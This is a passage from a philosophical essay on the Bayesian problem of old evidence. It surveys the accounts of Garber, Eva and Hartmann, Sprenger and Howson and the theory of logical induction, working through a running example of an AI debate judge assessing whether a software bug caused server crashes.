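Howson objects that the scheme is incoherent once we consider what its symbols mean, because background knowledge that includes the standards for a good explanation already implies X whenever X is true. A defender can answer by treating X as a single symbol, as Garber did.

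### Explanations that only make the facts probable

Hartmann and Fitelson let X mean "explains", hoping to cover hypotheses that make the evidence likely without entailing it. Debaters often rely on such explanations. For example, a failing disk can explain why a server crashed at midnight without guaranteeing that it would. Kinney (2019) argues in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence* that the conditions are either false or unjustified for such explanations.

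Suppose a patient has lung cancer, and the doctors wonder whether the patient smokes. If they already know how often smokers and non-smokers develop the disease, those frequencies fix their credence that the patient smokes. Learning that smoking explains lung cancer, in the sense of making it sufficiently probable, should not change that credence. Philosophers say that the frequencies screen off the explanation from the hypothesis that the patient smokes. If the doctors have only just learned the frequencies, then the frequencies are new evidence, and the problem of old evidence does not arise.

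That leaves cases with no frequency data. Kinney imagines two materials that are stored together only once, in a warehouse that catches fire. Chemists later develop a hypothesis which implies that storing the two together will probably start a fire. The explanation seems to support the hypothesis by itself, but Hartmann and Fitelson's first condition requires that the hypothesis be more likely to explain the fire if it is true than if it is false, given that the rival does not explain it. Kinney argues that we can't defend this condition by saying that a true theory of such fires is more likely to explain this one, because there are no other such fires for it to be a theory of. If the chemists appeal instead to general properties of the materials, they are relying on frequency data about those properties, and the data again screen off the explanation.

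In correspondence with Kinney, Fitelson suggested avoiding the problem by letting X mean that H is predictively accurate about E. Suppose researchers find that a straight line with a certain slope best fits their data, though nobody knows why, and a theory developed independently then implies that slope. The theory seems to gain support without any new data. Kinney replies that the theory entails that the line will fit, so Garber's account already covers the case.

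Kinney agrees that a probabilistic theory gains support when it turns out to explain what people have already observed. He criticizes Bayesian theory for failing to represent this.

Kinney's argument about the doctors assumes that anyone who has the data has also seen what they imply, but a bounded judge may not have. Suppose its files include ten thousand nights of server records, and a debater counts them and finds crashes on 30% of nights with a failing disk and on 1% of other nights. The judge learns something from the count, even though it already had the records. Still, Kinney is right that the two percentages should move the judge and that the debater adds nothing by calling the disk an explanation. When a hypothesis makes the facts only probable, a judge does better to ask how probable they would be under each answer than to ask whether the answer explains them.

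### The only available account

Eva and Hartmann think that most of this literature has concentrated on the wrong proposition. Imagine a large family of incompatible theories, and a proof that every one of them explains E. The proof would do little for any member of the family. What persuaded physicists in 1915, on this view, was that general relativity explained Mercury's orbit and no serious competitor did. They propose to replace X and R with a single proposition:

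A: H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E.

They need one condition, that H is more credible if A is true than if it is false:

P(H | A) > P(H | not-A)

People rarely become certain of a proposition like A. They only become more confident of it as they learn what H and its competitors can explain. Ordinary conditionalization does not cover this, because it applies when the judge becomes certain of what it learns. Eva and Hartmann therefore use a more general rule named after Jeffrey. Jeffrey conditionalization sets the new credence in H as follows:

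new P(H) = P(H | A) × new P(A) + P(H | not-A) × new P(not-A)

If the new credence in A is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization. It applies only if the judge's credences in H given A and in H given not-A have not changed.

The result they prove is that if the judge becomes more confident of A, it becomes more confident of H.

1. Before the change, P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not-A) × P(not-A). This is a basic law of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* lists under the name "mixing".
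2. Subtract this from the formula for the new credence. Since P(not-A) is 1 − P(A) both before and after, the difference simplifies to

   new P(H) − P(H) = [P(H | A) − P(H | not-A)] × [new P(A) − P(A)]

3. By their condition, the first bracket is positive. If the judge has become more confident of A, the second is positive too, and so the credence in H has risen.

Sprenger's complaint about Earman's condition also applies to this one. P(H | A) is greater than P(H | not-A) exactly when learning A would raise the credence in H, so Eva and Hartmann assume that A supports H and prove only that a partial step towards A also supports it. But their assumption is much easier to accept than Earman's, because A rules out the possibility that the rival does equally well, which is what makes X hard to interpret. Their assumption also allows for cases in which X alone does not support H because every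 serious competitor already explains E.

Using A alone loses detail. In the table, A corresponds to the top right cell, which has probability 0.25. P(H | A) is 0.8, and P(H | not-A) is 0.3, the average of the other three cells. When the first debater shows X, the probability of A rises to 0.5. Jeffrey conditionalization on A then gives a credence in the bug of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55, whereas the full table gave 0.6. The rule's result is too low because learning X also rules out the cell where only the disk explains the crashes, which raises P(H | not-A) from 0.3 to 0.4.

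The error would be larger if the judge learned only that exactly one of the two hypotheses explains the crashes. The probability of A would again rise to 0.5 and the rule would again give 0.55, but the table gives 0.45, the average of 0.8 and 0.1. Eva and Hartmann think that nothing is lost by treating A as a single unit in the standard historical examples. But a debate judge usually hears about the two explanations separately and should keep track of them separately.

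Such a judge can still use Jeffrey conditionalization by applying it to X. Suppose the first debater's demonstration is long, and afterward the judge is 80% confident in X, the claim that the bug would explain the crashes. Its credence in the bug is 0.6 given X and 0.25 given not-X, so its new credence should be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.53. This is correct if the speech affected the judge's view of the bug only by making X more probable.

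### When nobody has thought of the true rival

R concerns the best rival anyone has proposed, and A concerns the available hypotheses. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit is a good test of both, because for more than half a century the available hypotheses did not include the right one. Le Verrier proposed that an unobserved planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury, and Hugo von Seeliger proposed a ring of matter around the sun. According to *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript*, from the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Einstein hoped by 1907 that a new theory of gravitation would explain the anomaly, but he did not present the explanation until 18 November 1915.

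Suppose a judge in the 1860s takes H to be that Vulcan exists, and finds no other explanation adequate. Le Verrier shows that a suitable planet would account for the anomaly. As far as this judge can tell, A is true. If it uses the numbers in the table, its credence in Vulcan rises to 0.8, although there was no such planet. Asking whether the other answer explains the same facts would not have helped, because nobody at the time could have stated the other answer.

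The judge's error is the 0.8, which leaves only 0.2 for every alternative to Vulcan, including theories nobody had yet devised. Eva and Hartmann's condition requires only that Vulcan be more credible if it is the only available account than if it is not, and a number lower than 0.8 could satisfy that. But they also describe the judge as becoming more confident that H is the only possible way to account for the evidence. The lack of other available accounts supports that conclusion only to the extent that people have searched well for them. Eva and Hartmann link their proposal to the no-alternatives argument, which Richard Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger analysed in 2015. In that argument, the failure to find an alternative to a theory counts in its favour when scientists have made a significant effort to find one.

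A judge can allow for this when it fills in the table. Suppose it thinks that, even if the bug is the only available explanation, there is a 50% chance that the true cause is something nobody has suggested. The top right number can then be at most 0.5. If it is 0.5 and the other numbers are unchanged, the judge's credence starts at 0.35 and rises only to 0.45 when it learns X. Ruling out the disk as well raises it to 0.5 rather than 0.8.

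The way a debate frames its question affects how likely the debaters are to raise a rival explanation that has been left out. If one debater must argue that the bug caused the crashes and the other that the failing disk did, neither gains by pointing out that a nightly backup could have caused them. If the second debater only has to argue that the bug is not to blame, the backup helps their case as much as the disk does, so they have a reason to look for it.

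## Imagining the evidence away

In Garber's answer, the judge learns the entailment. Other philosophers and statisticians instead apply Bayes' theorem to the crashes themselves (E). The judge sets aside its knowledge of the crashes and estimates how probable they would be with and without the bug. These estimates are counterfactual credences, written p*, which the judge would have if it did not know E. Glymour's argument does not apply to them because p*(E) is below 1.

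### From 0.4 to 0.87

Howson proposed an account of this kind in 1984. As Sprenger describes it, a person removes E from their background knowledge and measures the support for H by how far learning E would then shift their odds on H. This is easiest when H is statistical. A hypothesis about a coin's bias gives a probability to any run of heads and tails, and that probability is the same whether or not someone has already seen the run.

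Howson used this method to answer the static question, but a judge can also try it when the debater speaks. Suppose the judge saw no connection between the crashes and the bug when it read the log. It would have given three such crashes a probability of 0.1 whether or not the bug was present. The likelihood ratio was 0.1 / 0.1, or 1, so reading the log left the judge's credence in the bug at 0.4.

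The debater then shows that a release with the bug was bound to crash at those times, which raises p*(E | H) to 1. The argument doesn't concern releases without the bug, so p*(E | not-H) stays at 0.1. The likelihood ratio is now 10, so the odds of the bug rise from 2:3 to 20:3, and the judge's credence in it rises from 0.4 to about 0.87.

This approach is close to I. J. Good's evolving probability, but Garber's complaints about old evidence and lack of guidance do not apply here, because the judge can raise p*(E | H) and keeps p*(H) and p*(E | not-H) fixed when it does.

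The result of 0.87 differs from the 0.75 in Garber's table because the two calculations use different inputs. Under Garber's numbers, X has a probability of 0.75 with the bug and about 0.17 without it, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. His theory did not require those numbers. The 0.87 depends on how surprising the crashes would be without the bug, which the judge can check against the history of other releases. But the calculation also assumes that X without the log is no evidence about the bug, and a judge cannot assume that if they know overnight testing would have caught a bug with this effect.

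### Counting the crashes twice

If the debater repeats the point in a closing speech and the judge multiplies its odds by 10 again, the odds become 200 to 3 and the judge's credence rises to about 0.985 without any new evidence.

The mistake is in the second ratio. The judge has already updated on the crashes, and given that they happened, their probability is 1 with or without the bug, so the correct ratio for the repetition is 1.

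In *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, Jefferys (2007) argues that Glymour proved only that conditioning on E a second time changes nothing. Jefferys writes B for everything the reasoner knows apart from E. Glymour's premise that P(E) = 1 is then short for P(E | E and B) = 1, so the "prior" in his derivation already takes E into account. When the reasoner conditions on E for the first time, the relevant probability is P(E | B), which is usually well below 1.

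A judge can also count part of a fact's weight twice, which is harder to notice. Suppose it partly saw the connection when it read the log and thought the crashes twice as likely with the bug, 0.2 against 0.1. Its credence of 0.4 then already includes a factor of 2, and without the log it would have been 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. Once the debater has shown the entailment, the full ratio of 10 applies to those odds, giving 10 to 3, or 0.77. A judge who applies the 10 to its current odds gets 0.87, which is too high. To avoid this error, the judge can divide the new ratio by the old one and multiply its current odds by the result, here 5.

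### Was there ever a problem?

Jefferys thinks Glymour simply made an error. Newtonian mechanics predicts that Mercury's orbit will show no anomaly, and it still does after astronomers have found one. If P(E) = 1 made P(E | Newton) equal to 1, then Newton's theory would predict the anomaly, which is absurd.

He also imagines that Glymour has a friend, Tom, who shares his credences but has not heard about Mercury. When Glymour tells him, Tom conditionalizes and becomes more confident of general relativity. Glymour doesn't, because he already knew it. The two now have the same information and different credences, so at least one of them has made a mistake, and it can hardly be Tom.

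Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, agree that "there was never an actual problem". On their reading, P(E | H) was always a subjunctive, meaning how likely E would be if H were true. Everyone may know that John won the lottery, and it is still true that he was unlikely to win if the draw was fair. Their other example is a screening test for a disease that 1% of people have. It detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. A doctor looking at a positive result does not set its probability to 1. The doctor uses 0.99 and 0.05, and concludes that the patient has about a 17% chance of having the disease. (Reading the same report again leaves the figure at 17%. A second, independent positive test would raise it to about 80%.)

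By 2017 Howson had reached a similar position. He gave up his own counterfactual account, and with it the subjective Bayesianism he had defended for decades. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (Mayo, 2017) reports that he confirmed this when Mayo wrote to ask him. His reason was that subjective probabilities are supposed to be a person's actual degrees of belief, so someone who is certain of E but gives it a probability of 0.1 is misreporting how strongly they believe it.

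Howson turned to objective Bayesianism, which treats P(A | B) as the degree to which B makes A plausible, a kind of partial entailment. This probability depends on a stated list of information, and anyone may leave E off that list. For Mercury, the observed anomaly was 45 ± 5 arcseconds per century, and Einstein's theory predicted 43, so Howson set P(E | H) at 1. Classical theory made the observation extremely improbable, so he got a very large likelihood ratio and argued that the exact prior then hardly matters.

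He thinks a judge needs priors. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and then proposes that the tosses came out exactly as they did and that most of the moon is made of green cheese. This hypothesis entails the result, so its likelihood ratio against "the coin is fair" is enormous, but nobody should believe it.

The ratio for Mercury may have been too small to make the prior unimportant, because Howson uses classical theory to represent every alternative to Einstein's. Mortera and Thompson cite a calculation by Jefferys and the statistician James Berger that put the ratio at only about 30 to 1. In a comment on Mayo's post, Jefferys explains that he and Berger compared general relativity with rivals that had a "fudge factor", such as an unseen planet, that could be adjusted to fit the anomaly. The prior still matters a good deal at a ratio of 30, since a prior of 0.4 becomes 0.95 and a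 prior of 0.05 becomes 0.61.

Other philosophers have moved away from degrees of belief. Huber (2012), in *degrees of belief as basis for scientific reasoning*, argues that Bayesians must give up the subjective interpretation of probability to get confirmation right. Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, holds that the probabilities in such reasoning are relations between propositions. These relations determine how confident people ought to be, but they don't depend on what anyone believes. On this view, the crashes were evidence of the bug whether or not anyone had noticed.

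That seems right for the static question, but it gives a bounded judge little advice. If the bug entails the crashes, the degree of support was 1 before the debater said anything, and the judge's 0.1 was a mistake. Climenhaga mentions in a note that it is a hard question whether such probabilities can guide reasoners who are not logically omniscient, and sets it aside. The question doesn't arise in Jefferys's example, because everyone in it knows from the start what each theory predicts.

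Howson's complaint about misreported beliefs has a fairly good answer. In *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, Fleisher (2021) argues that people do not use a single set of credences for everything. They have different information available for different tasks, and may sometimes divide it up on purpose. A judge can be certain of the crashes when deciding whether to restart the server, but leave that knowledge out when assessing what the crashes show about the bug. Fleisher thinks counterfactual accounts already rely on this kind of division.

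### Sprenger's combination

Sprenger combined counterfactual credences with Garber's idea of learning X. His p* belongs to someone who understands the relevant theory but is an imperfect logician and does not know all the observations. He compares this person to a scientist reviewing a journal article, who asks how probable the reported result would be if the theory were true and if it were false. He sets three conditions:

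- p*(E | H and X) = 1.
- p*(E | not-H and X) = p*(E | not-H and not-X), and both are above 0. If H is false, it makes no difference to E whether H would have entailed it.
- p*(E | H and not-X) is less than the odds of X given H divided by the odds of X given not-H.

For the second condition, Sprenger imagines a man who had to cancel a ski trip and mentions that he would have bought a new jacket if he had gone. His listeners learn nothing from this about whether he will buy one now.

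The third condition is easy to satisfy when X is at least as probable if H is true as if H is false. The ratio of odds is then at least 1, and the condition requires at most that E not be certain when H is true but does not entail E.

Sprenger proves from these conditions that p*(H | E and X) is greater than p*(H | E). Suppose that before reading the log, the judge has a credence of 0.4 in the bug and 0.2 in X, and treats the two as independent. It gives the crashes a probability of 0.1 unless the bug is present and entails them. Then p*(E | H) is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the likelihood ratio for the crashes is 2.8. Reading the log raises the judge's credence in the bug from 0.4 to 0.65. When the debater demonstrates X, the ratio becomes 10 and the credence rises to 0.87. This is the same final credence as in the simpler calculation, but part of the increase now comes before the debate,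 because the judge already suspected that the bug entails the crashes.

Sprenger splits the question into parts that a judge can estimate. He does not derive the rise from something weaker, because the third condition, given the other two, is equivalent to the conclusion. Suppose the judge who knows about overnight testing gives X a probability of 0.05 if the bug is present and 0.5 if it is not. The ratio of odds is about 0.053, which is below 0.1, so the third condition fails. This judge's credence in the bug is 0.49 after it reads the log and falls to 0.4 when it learns X.

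A second theorem replaces the 1 in the first condition with 1 − ε, for some small ε, and tightens the third condition by the same factor. Sprenger intends this for explanations that fall short of entailment, and for proofs so complex that scientists have some doubt about them. In the second case X has to mean something like "the debater has produced an apparently sound demonstration", because if X meant that H entails E, there would be no chance of H being true and E false. If the judge puts p*(E | H and X) at 0.9, the ratio is 9 and its credence in the bug is 0.86 instead of 0.87. A modest doubt about the demonstration therefore lowers the judge's credence only slightly, provided that an apparently sound demonstration was equally likely with and without the bug.

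Like Garber, Sprenger holds that learning X adds nothing if someone built H to explain E. A debater might read the log and then describe a bug that crashes servers at exactly those three times. The likelihood ratio is still 10, but the judge must apply that ratio to the credence it would have given that particular bug without the log. If that credence was one in a thousand, it rises to about one in a hundred.

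Mortera and Thompson use a murder case to show how much this can matter. The defendant says the killer was Samoan, and a DNA report on blood from the scene points to a Samoan. They assume that a guilty defendant who knew about the report would certainly tell this story, while one who didn't know would tell it with probability 0.05. An innocent defendant who saw a Samoan killer would tell it either way. The story is therefore strong evidence for the defendant only if he told it before he knew about the report.

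### Does this answer the question the judge asked?

Pregel calls Sprenger's theorem "an elegant solution to the wrong problem". The physicists who became more confident in 1915 already knew about Mercury's orbit, but Sprenger's theorem is about people who do not. Pregel says that to answer the dynamic question, Sprenger would have to show that P(H | X) is greater than P(H) for someone whose credence in E is already 1.

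The best reply is one that Pregel considers and rejects. If the judge's actual credences are its counterfactual ones conditionalized on E, then Sprenger's inequality is exactly the one that Pregel asked for. This condition holds for the judge in the last example, which had a view about the bug, read the log and updated. Its actual credences are 1 in E, 0.65 in H, and 0.87 in H given X.

Pregel objects that actual credences satisfy P(H | X) = P(H), so identifying the two sets of credences would invalidate Sprenger's result. But he derived that equation for an ideal reasoner with P(X) = 1. This judge's credence in X is below 1 until the debater speaks, so the objection seems to fail.

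It has more force against the historical cases. Nobody had a credence in general relativity before learning about Mercury, because the theory did not exist. Pregel reports that Sprenger and Hartmann later described their question as a "hybrid" one, about whether X should confirm H for scientists in general, whatever happened in the mind of its discoverer. He thinks that question is worth answering but is different from the dynamic problem.

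### Whose credences are they?

All these calculations need a value for p*, and there may not be one. Eells points out that without E, people might never have thought of H. He adds that knowing E might once have saved a person's life, in which case they would have no credences at all had they not known E.

Patrick Maher answers that the judge can stipulate that its counterfactual self can form credences in H and E. The judge also doesn't need exact values to know that E supports H, as long as E supports H under every reasonable p*. If p*(E | not-H) could be anything from 0.05 to 0.3, the judge's credence in the bug after the demonstration lies between 0.69 and 0.93. The judge can then say that the bug is probably there, but not if it must be 90% sure.

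Maher objects with the example of a novelist, Schreiber, who takes his popularity as evidence that his work is important. Schreiber knows that unpopular novelists tend to decide that the public has no taste, and that he would have done the same in their place. If he asks what he would have thought without knowing that he was popular, his answer will reflect the excuses he would have made for being unpopular. A judge should therefore ask what its present understanding of servers implies about the crashes when it leaves the log out, rather than try to predict what an ignorant version of itself would have said. This is closer to what Sprenger's reviewer does.

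Leaving the log out is also difficult. Charles Chihara objected in 1987 that E is tied to the judge's other beliefs. A judge who is certain of E is also certain of "E or Q" and "E or not-Q", for any Q, and those two together imply E, so deleting E alone achieves nothing. The judge also holds some beliefs only because E happened, such as that an engineer opened a ticket about the crashes. If it forgets the log but remembers the ticket, it will think the crashes almost certain whether or not it assumes the bug exists.

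Howson wrote in *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991) that Chihara's objections were easy to dissolve, but by 2017 he accepted that some evidence is too entangled to remove. Pregel finds the problem especially bad for Mercury, because going back to 1859 gives the beliefs of the wrong period, and nobody can work out what physics would have been like in 1915 if the anomaly had gone unnoticed. Xu, in *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas*, also doubts that anyone can compute the counterfactual background knowledge.

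A judge can avoid much of this by listing what it may use, such as the code, the job schedule and the record of earlier releases, and estimating the probability of the crashes from that list, instead of trying to subtract the evidence from everything it knows. This is practical for a log file, where the relevant information is limited and mostly written down, but much less so for a scientific theory.

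### Estimating without hindsight

Even with a good list, the judge knows the outcome, which exposes it to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. A judge who has read about three midnight crashes may feel that servers often crash at midnight. The table shows how this affects its credence in the bug after a sound demonstration, starting from 0.4.

| p*(E given not-H) | Likelihood ratio | Credence in the bug |
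|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The bottom row shows Glymour's result, which complete hindsight would produce. Because the demonstration fixes p*(E | H) at 1, hindsight can only raise the other probability, so the judge will be too slow to change its mind. When H merely makes E probable, hindsight can raise both probabilities and still weaken the evidence. Suppose the right values are 0.5 and 0.05, a ratio of 10. If hindsight moves each halfway to 1, they become 0.75 and 0.525, and the ratio falls to about 1.4.

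A debater can also push the judge the other way. If the debater arguing that there is a bug persuades the judge that such crashes would have a probability of only 0.01 without one, the judge's credence rises to 0.985, the same figure it would reach by counting the crashes twice.

The obvious protection is to take the number from records. If releases without the bug had three midnight crashes in one of ten comparable periods, 0.1 is a reasonable estimate, and neither debater can move it much by talking. Without records, the judge can ask someone in the position of Glymour's friend Tom, who knows the system but has not seen the log. An AI judge can ask a second copy of itself, giving it the same files except the log and anything written because of the crashes. This would work less well for Mercury, because the copy would have learned about the anomaly in training.

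## Credences for a reasoner who cannot finish the calculation

The examples so far have assumed credences such as 0.4 in X, the proposition that the timing bug (H) entails the midnight crashes (E). But the judge has the code, which already determines whether X is true, so it is not obvious what could make 0.4 a better credence than 0.9.

Nobody has computed the digit of pi 10^100 places after the decimal point, and until someone does, a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possible values seems right. Standard probability theory forbids these credences because it requires a reasoner to be as sure of the right digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2 (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *Logical Induction*, 2016).

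### Worlds the reasoner has not ruled out

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) begins with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the standard theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Hacking's remedy was to change which possibilities count in the betting test for coherence. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, explains that Hacking replaced logically possible worlds with personally possible ones, which are those the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other kind of thinking. A world in which the digit is a 3 may be logically impossible, but it stays personally possible until the judge computes the digit. A credence of 0.1 in each of the ten values therefore passes the test, while 0.3 in each fails because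 the judge would pay up to $3 for ten $1 bets, one on each value, despite already knowing that exactly one will win.

Under this rule, the judge must be certain of a logical truth once it has ruled out every world where that truth fails. Unlike Garber's local language, the rule does not require certainty about every tautology.

As Eells complained, the rule barely constrains someone who has thought very little. In Pettigrew's example, a person has credences in three sentences, A, B and "A or B", but has not noticed that the third is the disjunction of the first two. All eight combinations of truth values are personally possible for them, so the rule allows any credences, even a lower credence in "A or B" than in A.

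### A short list of sentences

In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed limiting a reasoner, at any time, to a finite list of sentences and to proofs whose steps all come from that list. Its credences must obey the laws of probability, but only for the logical relations those proofs establish. If such a proof leads from A to B, for example, the reasoner's credence in B must be at least as high as its credence in A.

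Suppose the list contains the ten claims about the digit and the claim that exactly one of them is true. The reasoner may then give each of the ten a credence of 0.1. If it adds every line of the calculation that produces the digit, it must be certain of the right answer. This standard is stricter than Hacking's, because a judge who overlooks a short proof within its own list has made a mistake even if it never notices.

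But it is hard to say what belongs on the list. A judge whose list includes the steps of the debater's demonstration should have been certain of X before the debater spoke, while a judge whose list omits them may doubt X. Gaifman accepted that credences shift with context in this way. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make such shifts part of their theory. Like Fleisher, they give one person several sets of credences for different purposes, and as the person's attention moves, new batches of obvious logical information become available.

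### Learning logic and paying for it

Pettigrew keeps Hacking's personally possible worlds and adds an account of learning in which a proof, like an observation, rules out worlds.

When a judge rules out worlds by learning a sentence in which it already had a credence, such as X, it should conditionalize. It can also rule out worlds without learning any such sentence. The person who realizes that the third sentence means "A or B" rules out four of the eight worlds, but had not assigned a credence to any sentence that was true in exactly the other four. Garber's condition K* involves this second kind of learning. A judge who works out what X means rules out the state in which H and X are true and E is false. Adding a sentence to describe that discovery would not help, because the judge would first have to learn what the new sentence means.

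Pettigrew also answers Eells's complaint, with an argument he credits to Hacking. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who conditionalizes should never expect free information to make their decisions worse. If the information has a cost, they should get it when the expected improvement is worth more than that cost. Suppose someone offers the judge $10 for naming the digit of pi. A guess is worth $1 on average and the computed answer is worth $10, so the judge should compute the digit only if this costs less than $9. A judge can therefore be criticized for skipping a one-minute check that could reverse an important verdict, but not for declining to compute the digit when that would cost more than $9. An ideal reasoner, for whom thinking takes no time or effort, should know every logical truth.

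Pettigrew leaves open what he calls the input problem, which is how reasoning comes to rule out a world. This is a serious gap for a debate judge. After a forty-step demonstration, the judge may feel that X must be true, but the theory applies only once the judge has settled whether that feeling is justified.

None of these coherence rules explains why 0.1 is the right credence in each digit. A judge with a credence of 0.91 in 9 and 0.01 in each other digit also satisfies them. Garrabrant and colleagues say they would be suspicious of a reasoner who was almost sure of a 9 for no reason, and their theory gives grounds for that suspicion.

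### A market in unproved sentences

Logical induction treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. Garrabrant and colleagues define it as follows.

1. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 40 cents represents a credence of 0.4.
2. A slow deductive process proves theorems and adds them to a growing list. It could be a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database.
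3. A trader is a strategy that uses the day's number and the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. A trader's holdings have a range of possible values on each day, one for each way of assigning truth values to sentences that fits the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but can rise without limit.
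5. The market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 100, the trader has never risked more than $50. From then on it gains 50 cents a day, so its profit grows without limit, which means this market is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the deductive process then proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if neither is ever proved or refuted. Prices therefore must be consistent with known logical relations as well as known theorems.

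Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such a market for any deductive process. The program combines the possible traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and finds prices at which this large trader has no profitable trade. With a sentence such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents", a trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise would leave no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that switches from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither.

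### Why one digit in ten

Suppose the market kept selling shares in "this digit is a 7" for 5 cents each over a long series of distant digits. If about one digit in ten is a 7, every ten shares would cost a trader 50 cents and return about $1. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could profit by selling. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits, in which case a trader could use it and prices would have to follow its predictions.

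A credence of 0.1 that a very remote digit of pi has a given value is reasonable because no feasible method of prediction does better. The formal result covers any sequence of sentences that looks random to every reasoner with the same running time as the logical inductor. The digits must be very remote because a program can compute the nth digit of pi in time roughly proportional to n, so the nth digit would be too easy to predict on day n.

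Logical inductors are also well calibrated in the long run, meaning about 30% of the sentences they price near 30 cents turn out to be true. If the deductive process settles earlier cases soon enough for traders to learn from them, the prices are unbiased.

Prices can also be right long before a proof is found. If an efficient program generates a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long each theorem takes to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them. Once Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he could reasonably believe the next one before checking it.

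A judge can do something similar with X. If 70% of comparable demonstrations have passed careful checking, 0.7 is a reasonable credence in the next one before the judge has examined it. If the judge knows that short demonstrations pass more often than long ones, it should use a different figure for each. This record is less useful when a prover chooses which theorems to reveal, since the next claim may then be unlike the earlier ones.

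Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests another use for logical induction, in AI agents that can read each other's code. An agent may have to decide whether to cooperate with a program before it can prove how the program will behave. Logical induction lets the agent update its confidence while it waits for a proof.

### Why the theory does not settle one argument

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen desirable properties for a reasoner that is uncertain about logic. The last is the ability to count old evidence in favour of a new theory. They show that logical induction has the first twelve, but call its status on the last "interesting but unclear".

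The criterion does give some support for using old evidence. Suppose that conjectures that neatly explain known mathematical facts usually turn out to be provable, and that the market keeps underpricing them. A trader could profit by buying shares in each new conjecture of this kind, so the market must eventually stop underpricing them. But this correction requires a long series of similar cases that the deductive process eventually settles. The criterion does not determine how much more confident a reasoner should become in general relativity in November 1915, or in the timing bug after one demonstration.

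Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on finite changes makes the limitation precise. If we replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with any others, the result is still a logical inductor, because the criterion concerns only whether a trader's profits can grow without limit. A judge that hears one argument today could therefore raise its credence in the bug from 0.4 to 0.75, lower it to 0.1 or leave it unchanged without violating the criterion.

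The program that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed produces definite prices every day. But they say their bounds on how fast its prices improve are poor, and they call the approach "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also concede, in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that the way the program updates is "not very transparent", so a judge could not tell from its prices why an argument deserved a particular response.

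Some of the freedom may be unavoidable. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models fair bets on unproved mathematical statements. It relates them to Doron Zeilberger's idea of a semi-rigorous proof, which makes a statement highly probable instead of certain. MacFie concludes that such probabilities would be partly subjective.

### When the way of learning matters

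For a single argument, then, the judge is left with conditionalization, or with Jeffrey's more general rule if it remains unsure of X. Both assume rigidity, which means that learning something leaves credences conditional on it unchanged. If L is what the judge learns, rigidity requires, for every proposition A:

new P(A | L) = old P(A | L)

Once the judge is certain of L, the left side is simply its new credence in A, which gives the usual rule.

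In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues that learning often violates rigidity. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and someone has bet that all three will land heads. The bettor then learns L, that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. The probability of three heads was 1/8 and the probability of L was 3/4, so conditionalization gives three heads a new probability of 1/6. Yablo agrees with that figure if the bettor learned L from a sign saying only that the two coins did not both land tails.

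Suppose instead that the bettor sees one of these two coins land heads but can't tell whose it is, while a curtain hides the other. The hidden coin has an even chance of heads, so the probability that both landed heads is 1/2, and the probability of three heads is 1/4.

| How the bettor learns L | Al's and Betty's coins both heads | All three heads |
|---|---|---|
| A sign announces it | 1/3 | 1/6 |
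| One unidentified coin lands heads in view | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two glimpses of heads, with credence 3/4 that Al's coin was among them and 3/4 that Betty's was | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| The same, with credences of 4/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 |

In the third row, the bettor may have glimpsed the same coin twice. The two credences of 3/4 imply a credence of 1/2 that the bettor saw both coins. If the bettor saw only one, the other still has an even chance of heads, so the probability that both landed heads is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

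A defender of conditionalization will say that the bettor learned more than L. In the second row, the bettor learned that the visible coin landed heads, and conditionalizing on that gives 1/4. Yablo replies that a complete description of the evidence would often be "bafflingly complex", and that nobody could say beforehand how probable three heads would be given that description. He proposes a rule called active conditioning, which resembles Jeffrey's. The person considers each fact that the experience might have revealed, and averages:

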